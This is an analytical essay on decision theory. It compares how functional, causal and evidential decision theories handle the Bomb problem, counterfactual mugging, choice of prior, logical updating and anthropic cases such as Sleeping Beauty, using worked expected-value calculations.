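Demski judges the agent's choice by its expected utility under the prior, and by that standard she is right to take Left. In his view, objecting that she sometimes burns to death is like objecting to a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. Vaniver compares the objection to mocking passengers for boarding a plane that later crashed, and argues that they should be judged by what they knew when they boarded.

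The comparison with passengers supports a different decision from the one the agent in Bomb faces. The passengers boarded before anyone knew about the crash, whereas she can see the bomb and can still pay $100 to avoid it. Their decision is more like committing to take Left before the prediction, which CDT would also favor if she could do it. A closer comparison is a gambler who has lost and must decide whether to pay, because he still has a choice after learning the result.

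Soares and Fallenstein hold that a theory that looks for the best policy captures "the best available action" better than one that compares actions alone. They trace the approach to David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 that an agent should choose among global policies. In game-theoretic terms, as Demski noted, the FDT agent follows the plan that is best for the game as a whole. A CDT agent's plan must also be best from every point she might reach.

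MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could treat all the theories as ways of ranking decision rules, some by expected utility given the present observation and others by expected utility without conditioning on it. With D at $1,000,000, the rule "take Left on seeing a bomb" has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁸ dollars before the agent looks and $1,000,000 after she sees the bomb. Both figures are correct, but the parties disagree about which one should guide her.

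MacAskill rejects the first. In addition to his avocado and hummus example, he says that it is not compelling to judge an agent by how well she does in possible worlds other than her own. EDT and CDT could also do well by that standard, depending on which worlds one counts. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that once the agent sees the bomb, she is no longer uncertain, so the probability of 10⁻²⁴ no longer applies.

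### How agents come to face the problem

Demski's main answer is that nobody should pose a decision problem without having in mind a definite way of putting agents into the situation. He calls this the "construction" of the problem, and he would judge agents by how well they do under it. In Bomb, the construction includes the prediction. If 10²⁴ agents who would take Left go through it, about one of them burns to death and the rest pay nothing. The same number of agents who would take Right pay about $10²⁶ in total.

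Some thought experiments describe situations that certain agents could never face. If the predictor in Bomb were infallible, for example, it would never leave a bomb for someone who would take Left on seeing it. She could then never be in the situation MacAskill describes, though she could still say what she would do in it.

The rule is useful because under it, anyone who poses a problem has to settle questions like Dai's. FDT gives one answer if the predictor simulates the agent seeing an empty box and a different answer if the predictor simulates her seeing a bomb. In a third construction of the problem, someone puts a bomb in front of the agent and tells her a false story about a predictor. If she knows that this is how she got there, she should take Right under all three theories.

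But the rule does not show that she should ignore what she has seen. Demski acknowledged that MacAskill describes the problem after the agent has updated, and that evaluating it by the prior in a sense changes the problem. For EDT and CDT, her present beliefs and the payoffs are enough to define the problem, so Bomb is the same as an unexplained choice between death and a $100 fee. A defender of those theories can accept that every problem needs a history and still hold that the history matters only as evidence about the agent's present situation.

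The discussion of Heighn's post was about the same issue. Heighn argued that someone who takes Left will almost never be in the situation described. Achmiz replied that the problem stipulates that she is in it, so the probability of that is about 1. Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, said that critics and defenders were considering different problems. On his reading, nothing guarantees that the described situation is real. An agent can be treated as a function from observations to decisions, and a function has a definite value even for an input it never receives.

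Achmiz answered that a function nobody ever runs returns nothing. Nesov is right about functions, because 6288 + 1048 is 7336 whether or not anyone works it out, and a predictor can rely on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. This explains how an agent's response to a bomb can affect the prediction when there is no bomb, but it gives an agent who sees a bomb no reason to think the bomb is unreal.

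*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, proposes comparing decision theories only on problems in which the agent knows in advance what kinds of simulation there might be. If a predictor may deceive the simulated agent about which problem it faces, one can design a problem in which any given theory loses. The post describes a mirror image of Newcomb's Revenge, called "Newcomb's Apology", in which the demon rewards people who would one-box in the original problem. FDT agents then receive $1,001,000 and CDT agents $1,000. The post gives Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology equal weight, so they cancel out. The proposed restriction doesn't exclude Bomb, however, because in the consistent version an agent can know exactly how the predictor works and still face the same choice.

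### Whether she might be the simulation

Some defenders deny that the FDT agent knowingly chooses to burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that she cannot know whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms, depending on a coin toss she cannot remember. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. She cannot follow separate advice for tails, because she cannot tell how the coin landed. Likewise, according to the post, an agent who sees a bomb may be the simulated one, who will not burn if she takes Left.

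Uncertainty about whether she is simulated does not by itself favor Left. Suppose the agent cares equally about her real and simulated selves and considers only what her present choice causes. If she is simulated, taking Left saves her real self $100, but if she is real, it kills her. With D at $1,000,000, she should take Left only if she is more than 99.99% sure that she is simulated.

She can be that sure she is the simulated agent if she already expects to take Left, since the simulated agent always sees a bomb and the real one almost never does. If she expects to take Right, both agents see a bomb. Assuming she treats being simulated and being real as equally likely, she should then give each a probability of about one half and take Right.

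The post avoids this dependence on her expectations by saying that she is both agents at different times and makes the same decision in both places. Taking Left then leads to the better result, but this is because the two choices are linked, as in equation (4), and not because she is uncertain which agent she is.

A reader of the post made the same point with a version of the case in which the predictor analyzes the agent's brain and never runs a simulation. The table for Bomb stays the same, so an FDT agent still takes Left, but there is no simulated person she might be. One could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a person is conscious, but that is a substantial claim about minds, and FDT does not depend on it.

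Dai thinks the possibility of being simulated helps MacAskill's argument if the agent cares only about whichever individual she now is. If she is simulated, she will cease to exist after choosing, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left burns her to death. She therefore prefers Right, however likely it is that she is simulated.

UDT cannot represent these preferences, because its utility function covers complete world histories and does not mark any individual in them as "me". In effect, a UDT agent also cares about her copies. Dai concedes that MacAskill's objection has force for humans, who plausibly have such preferences, but he sees no need to build them into an AI.

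Another reader answered that even a selfish person would want, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but said that if she has not bound herself, she can reasonably take Right when she sees the bomb. He did not know how to argue against her unless someone could show that such selfish values were mistaken.

His concession applies only when she might be the simulated agent. If the predictor analyzed her brain without simulating her, each possible history contains one agent, and a selfish utility function can pick her out. Left is then best for her when she evaluates it using her prior probabilities. So defenders try to make Left seem reasonable by suggesting that she might be simulated, but that possibility gives a selfish agent a reason to refuse Left.

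Bentham's Bulldog rejects the suggestion by stipulating that the simulated agent is not conscious and that the real agent knows she is conscious. He adds, as Dai does, that a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to the real agent. One LessWrong reader objected that if an agent can tell that she is conscious and her simulation is not, the two have different information, so the predictor can no longer rely on them to choose alike. This objection is fair if the difference affects their choices, but not if both reason and act the same way regardless.

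### A pragmatic version of FDT

Bentham's Bulldog also makes a more basic complaint, that FDT gives no advice until someone explains when two processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill had illustrated the difficulty with two calculators, the second of which shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The second calculator computes the same function as the first if its users take a minus sign to mean "positive", and a different function if they take it to mean "negative". The calculators' physical workings don't settle whether they compute the same function.

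The complaint that FDT gives no advice is hard to reconcile with the complaint about Bomb, because a theory that gives no advice cannot recommend burning. A critic can still make both complaints by arguing that FDT either gives no advice or, once its supporters fill in the details, gives the wrong advice in Bomb. The missing details also matter least when the predictor faithfully simulates the agent.

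The pragmatic version of FDT replaces the question of whether two algorithms are really the same with a practical test. The agent first works out what she would do under CDT. She then looks for processes whose inputs and outputs she can match with her own by relabelling them, as one can match the two calculators by swapping their signs. For each match, she calculates what she could gain by relying on it, allowing for the chance that it is false. She takes the CDT action if no match improves on it.

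If the simulation in Bomb doesn't match the agent, the bomb is there whatever she does. Under this procedure, with D at $1,000,000, she should therefore take Left only if she is more than 99.99% sure of the match. The same threshold applies to her general doubts about the predictor's story. The procedure doesn't remove MacAskill's objection, because in his example she has enough evidence to meet this threshold.

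The theory's author accepts this and tries to make the result less strange with an analogy to extortion. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses to pay. He therefore attacks only companies that he expects to pay. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing to taking Left. The extortionist will almost never attack a company that would refuse, but if he misjudges one, it loses its data. In game theory, a good strategy often does badly in some branch of the game.

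The analogy adds a motive that the predictor in Bomb lacks. This doesn't change the agent's calculation, which depends only on how the predictor responds to the prediction, but it may change readers' intuitions, because a company that refuses to pay also discourages future attacks, whereas MacAskill's agent is alone in the universe. The author doubts that the word "rational" can settle whether to judge the branch or the policy.

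### Separating acts from dispositions

MacAskill proposes a "global" form of CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else by their expected effects. Under this theory, the best disposition to have before the prediction in Bomb is to take Left, but the best act after seeing the bomb is to take Right. Like Parfit, he holds that a good disposition can lead to an irrational act. He thinks it is odd to compare FDT, EDT and CDT as rivals, because Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure an agent should run, while supporters of EDT and CDT ask which acts are rational.

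Demski replied that one can also evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. By global CDT's own standard, the best output for an agent's algorithm on seeing the bomb is Left, because causing the algorithm to have that output would also change the prediction. He thinks the levels of evaluation should agree, so that the best procedures follow the best policies and the best policies consist of the best actions. MacAskill denies this, and Demski's remark about outputs does not show that an act is rational because it implements the best output.

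A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* drew a similar distinction between the most rational action in one situation and the most rational algorithm across all situations. The best algorithm may then take an irrational action without contradiction. Another reader found it confusing to say that one does not want to die in the desert while calling the algorithm that leads there better. But a supporter of global CDT can call that algorithm worse and still hold that refusing to pay, once in the city, is the rational act.

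In July 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed making the second subject a separate field called "commitment theory". Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study which choices an agent would have wanted to commit to. The contributor argued that every agent should make a single "great commitment", as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who has made this commitment will pay the driver and refuse blackmail, even if she thinks at the time that she is acting irrationally.

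The contributor also rewrites Bomb to remove Dai's ambiguity. The new version has no note and doesn't mention a simulation. The predictor foresees what the agent will do if she sees a bomb in Left, and Right contains a glitter bomb that would take her hours to clean up. An agent who has made the great commitment takes Left, in terror, out of loyalty to her past self. The contributor admits that whether a human could go through with this is an empirical question. A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is more doubtful about commitments in general, noting that someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide tomorrow whether to do it.

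This proposal lets a causal theorist accept much of FDT's practical advice without calling it rational to take Left and burn, but it covers fewer cases than FDT. An agent who has never made the commitment and already sees the bomb has no causal reason to make it now, since the predictor is dead and the bomb is in place. Under commitment theory she can take Right and regret that she did not commit sooner, whereas under equation (4) she should take Left whether or not she ever committed.

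## Which evidence the prior already contains

To use equation (4), an agent must decide which of her evidence belongs in the prior P and which in the observation x. Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for this. They call x an "observation history", which could cover everything she has ever seen. But they leave x out when she observes nothing "during a decision problem", as in the original Newcomb's problem. In that problem, she knows that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. She must have learnt this from experience, so P already contains some of what she has seen.

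In the transparent-box problem, P contains the predictor's record and x contains the agent's observation that the box is full. If she also adds that observation to P before applying the equation, she conditions first and intervenes second, so she takes both boxes if she was sure enough beforehand that she would. Even if she was certain that she would one-box, her expected payoffs become $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, instead of $990,010 and $11,000.

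An agent can also move evidence from x to P as time passes. Suppose Omega asks on Monday for $100, due on Tuesday. On Monday the agent treats the request as x. Heads and tails are equally likely in P, so paying has an expected value of $4,950 and she decides to pay. Overnight she adds Monday's evidence to P. On Tuesday P rules out heads, so paying has an expected value of −$100 and she refuses. Omega can foresee this, so she would have won nothing if the coin had landed heads.

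### An agent who hears of predictors late in life

Suppose a fifty-year-old agent has never heard of predictors. One morning she learns from good evidence that they exist. That afternoon, Omega tells her that the coin it tossed yesterday landed tails and asks her for $100. Omega predicts her behavior from a brain scan it made ten years ago.

She could use the probabilities that she had, or should have had, before any experience. Suppose Omega's game had a probability of one in a billion by that standard. Paying is then worth a billionth of $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so she pays, no matter when she learnt about predictors.

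But she must also weigh every other remote possibility by its prior probability. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update on her observations. If Lizard World also has a prior probability of one in a billion and the lizards would pay $10,000, refusing Omega is worth about twice as much as paying. Her fifty years on Earth make no difference, because that evidence is in x. The case resembles the one with No-mega, but Demski uses it to argue that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in, and that a broad prior contains many Lizard Worlds.

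Her probabilities at the time of the scan are better informed. At forty she knew that she lived on Earth, and Omega had not yet tossed the coin. She therefore pays, as long as she gave Omega's game some probability. But suppose Omega had scanned her this morning, after she read in the newspaper that the coin had landed tails. P would then rule out heads and she would refuse, even though Omega's prediction would still depend on her output.

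The date of the prediction matters more under CDT than under FDT. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that a predictor might examine an agent's DNA at birth. In that case, a CDT agent who makes a plan any time afterwards will plan to take both boxes, because she can no longer affect the prediction. An FDT agent's output affects the prediction no matter when the predictor made it, so the date gives her no reason to treat earlier and later evidence differently.

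In practice, philosophers take P from the statement of the problem. Under P, Omega is certain to be real and reliable, the coin is fair, and paying has an expected value of $4,950. Demski notes that this takes more judgment than it seems. In the usual statement, Omega announces that the coin landed tails, and the theorist must construct a prior in which heads was equally likely. The fifty-year-old learnt about predictors and about the coin on the same day, but the theorist puts the first fact in P and the second in x. Outside a thought experiment, the fifty-year-old would have to make this division herself.

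*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on LessWrong, suggests using the graph to decide which observations the prior includes. Before the agent sets her output, she forgets her observations of anything downstream of it and keeps the rest. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she forgets that box B is full but remembers the predictor's track record. She therefore puts the chance of a correct prediction at 99%, whatever she expected to do, and takes one box. In Parfit's hitchhiker, she pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. Under this rule alone, however, she refuses to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, because the coin is not downstream of her output and she remembers that it landed tails.

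Forgetting is also hard because she may have drawn other conclusions from what she saw. The post suggests that she might return to an earlier state of her beliefs, but it doesn't give a specific method.

### How long to keep using the same prior

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) reports that a week of conversations with supporters of UDT produced no agreement on how far back an agent should go when choosing her prior. The strongest view is that she should go back as far as possible, even to before she existed, because someone may have studied her program when deciding whether to create her. She would then know only what she could work out about the universe by pure reason, and any mistake in her prior would do more damage.

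The agent could instead use the prior she had when she was created, or shortly afterwards, when she knew some basic facts. She could not have thought through every possible commitment at once, which answers the post's question of why she would not simply make the commitments then. By not updating, she can work out each one when she needs it.

The post suggests that she use everything she now knows to choose policies for the future. The fifty-year-old would then refuse Omega's first request, since she never anticipated it, but could commit to paying in later games. This avoids Lizard World but gives up the $4,950 that a willingness to pay was worth before the toss. It also doesn't help an agent who can rewrite herself at the moment of her creation, when she still knows almost nothing.

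Demski tests the idea of a permanent prior with a longer version of the mugging. Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week to anyone willing to keep paying. The amounts are the same every week, so an agent who never updates on the toss pays for the rest of her life. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, after handing over $10,000 because of an outcome that didn't happen.

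Demski therefore considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, which lets the agent use an old prior as long as she eventually adds each observation to it. Under this requirement, she pays Omega for a while and then stops. It would also free her from the lizards, though he doesn't endorse it as a firm rule of rationality.

Another idea is to treat heads and tails as two parties who bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. If she maximizes the product of her final wealth on heads and on tails, she pays twice, since the product for two payments ($20,500 × $300) is slightly more than for three ($30,500 × $200). Demski presents this only as a toy model, because the party that loses by paying Omega gets nothing in return.

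One objection is that an agent who updates, even slowly, will sometimes wish she had committed in advance not to update. Demski replies that she would wish this only if she trusted her earlier prior, and she may have good reason not to. Suppose people want to build a machine that follows UDT with the human prior, but they don't know which of two candidates is the human prior. They would want the machine to find out which it is rather than act forever on an average of the two. A person who is still working out which prior she endorses is in much the same position.

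In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) also doubts that a fully satisfactory form of updatelessness exists. An agent has to use her prior to decide which information her later actions should depend on, and agents with different priors may choose conflicting plans.

### Possibilities the agent had never considered

The fifty-year-old may never have given predictors any probability because the idea had not occurred to her. In that case, her old prior has no variable for Omega's game, so equation (4) cannot be applied to it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that she construct a new prior. She asks what probability she should have given the new possibility at the outset, then follows the plan that would have been best under that prior. She pays Omega if she should have given its game some probability and no rival possibility outweighs it.

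One illustration is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She plans to keep going whatever he does, since a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. When he keeps going, it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

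Let p be the prior probability she should have given to meeting a crazy driver. Planning to keep going is worth −10p, because she crashes only into crazy drivers. Planning to swerve if he keeps going is worth −1, because a normal predictor will then keep going too. If p is 50%, she swerves. If p is 5%, she keeps going and crashes, even though she can work out that this driver is crazy because a normal predictor would have swerved. She has revised her prior to include crazy drivers without updating on what this driver did.

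Predictors can also exploit open-mindedness. A normal predictor might keep going just to make Alice think of crazy drivers. If she then decides that p should have been above 10%, she swerves and gets −1, when she could have gotten 0 by never reconsidering. Macé and colleagues accept this loss because the prior she now endorses favors swerving.

They leave open how she should choose the new probabilities. One proposal is to keep the ratios between her old ones, but discovering a new possibility may itself be evidence about the others.

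### What she proves and what she sees

FDT's prior also covers mathematics, so the agent needs a policy for what she proves as well as what she sees. Suppose Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin, with 0 in place of tails and 1 in place of heads. The agent initially thinks the two values are equally likely, then works out that the digit is 0. As with the coin, she pays if she judges by her original probabilities and refuses if she updates on the result.

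*Operationalizing FDT* recommends that an agent never update on observations but update, at least to some extent, on logical arguments. The agent therefore refuses to pay in the pi version unless she also adopts a rule against updating on logic. One reader of Demski's post similarly argues that an agent should keep her prior about physics but learn about logic.

The main argument for the split is that a prior about mathematics can be wrong. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that an agent who freezes her logical beliefs may follow a bad strategy forever because of an old mathematical mistake. She could still choose a separate output for each result of her calculations, as she does for each weather forecast. But she also needs mathematics to work out what each output is worth, and if her prior is wrong about that, a later proof may not correct the error.

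The boundary between reasoning and observation is hard to place. An agent who multiplies two numbers in her head is reasoning and may update on the answer, but if she reads the same answer off a calculator, she is observing and may not update on it. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that this boundary is "arbitrary and ugly" but offers no better one.

### Copies of the agent

A different problem arises when several copies of the agent make the same observation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one agent wakes up in a room, and if it lands tails, two exact copies wake up in identical rooms. Each agent is offered a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads, and each wants to maximize the total winnings.

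In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets any earlier awakening. Philosophers disagree about whether waking up is evidence of tails. "Halfers" say that she should still give tails a probability of 1/2, since she was certain to wake up either way. "Thirders" say 2/3, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. The problem is the standard example of updating on one's own location, meaning on which of several possible observers one is.

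The value of the bet depends both on this update and on how many copies the agent takes her choice to control:

| Probability of tails | Her choice controls | Value of taking the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Every copy | 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50 |
| 2/3 | One copy | 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3 = −$0.33 |
| 2/3 | Every copy | 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33 |

The first row uses equation (4) with a prior from before the toss. She refuses, which is correct because agents who accept lose an average of $0.50 per toss. In the last row she accepts because she counts the second copy twice, first as making tails more likely and then as doubling what she wins on tails. She would risk up to $4 to win $1, but she should risk at most $2.

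A CDT agent avoids this mistake because she controls only one copy, as in the second row. Updating on her location can also help her. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. Half the time, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. The other half, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that box. Halfers assign a probability of 1/4 to being the simulated agent, and thirders assign 1/3. If the agent cares about the real agent's winnings, one-boxing is better by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder, so she one-boxes without any logical arrows in her graph.

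Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to many other problems. They show that CDT combined with a generalized form of thirding permits the best advance plan as long as the predictor's behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy. It can fail to do so when a tiny change in policy makes the predictor's behavior jump. They also explain that their agent affects either her own physical choice or the prediction, depending on which copy she is, while an FDT agent affects both at once. An FDT agent who also updates on her location therefore belongs in the last row of the table.

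Ordinary evidence can also be double counted. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example from Paul Christiano, in which an agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains many copies of her, each with her own calculator, and she wants to maximize their total winnings. Every copy whose calculator reports "true" can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

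If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true"; if it is false, 1% do. The average value of the bet per copy, counting those who see "false", is:

Using the prior: 0.5 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000 = −$4.505

Updating first: 0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $0.88

An agent who updates on her observations before deciding takes a bet that she should clearly refuse. *Operationalizing FDT* therefore recommends that she never update on observations, rather than ignore only those downstream of her output. But she must then use a prior from before all experience, which brings back the Lizard World problem. The post acknowledges this drawback but offers no better solution.

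### The case for updating on one's location

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* answers the objection on behalf of EDT, whose followers also treat the copies' choices as linked. The post considers two bets on the Sleeping Beauty coin. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. The bookmaker adds a few cents to make each bet attractive. If she is a thirder and treats her choices on both awakenings as one, she values the second bet at 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0, plus the few cents, so she accepts it. With both bets, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

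According to the post, she would commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet if she could. If she couldn't, then on waking she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, and the post gives her no reason to decide as if it were still Sunday. A supporter of FDT will not accept this defense, because the theory is supposed to make such commitments unnecessary. With a prior from Sunday, the second bet's value under equation (4) is 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5, so she refuses it.

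The post's stronger argument is that double counting causes trouble only for an agent who cares about her copies and treats their choices as linked to her own. If double counting were a reason not to update, her opinion about how a coin landed would depend on her altruism and her decision theory, which seem irrelevant to the coin.

Armstrong avoids the question by starting from the decision instead of the probabilities. In his anthropic decision theory, a few principles determine what identical copies should do, given a full description of the problem that includes what they value. In the two-room example, copies who care about their total winnings should risk up to $2 to win $1, while copies who care about the average per copy should risk only up to $1. Neither answer requires the copies to agree on the probability of tails.

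An FDT agent can avoid the problem in a similar way. She may believe that tails is twice as likely as heads and still use even odds in equation (4), just as she believes that box B is full while she imagines it empty. But then P no longer represents her beliefs, and FDT's supporters need another account of where P's probabilities come from.
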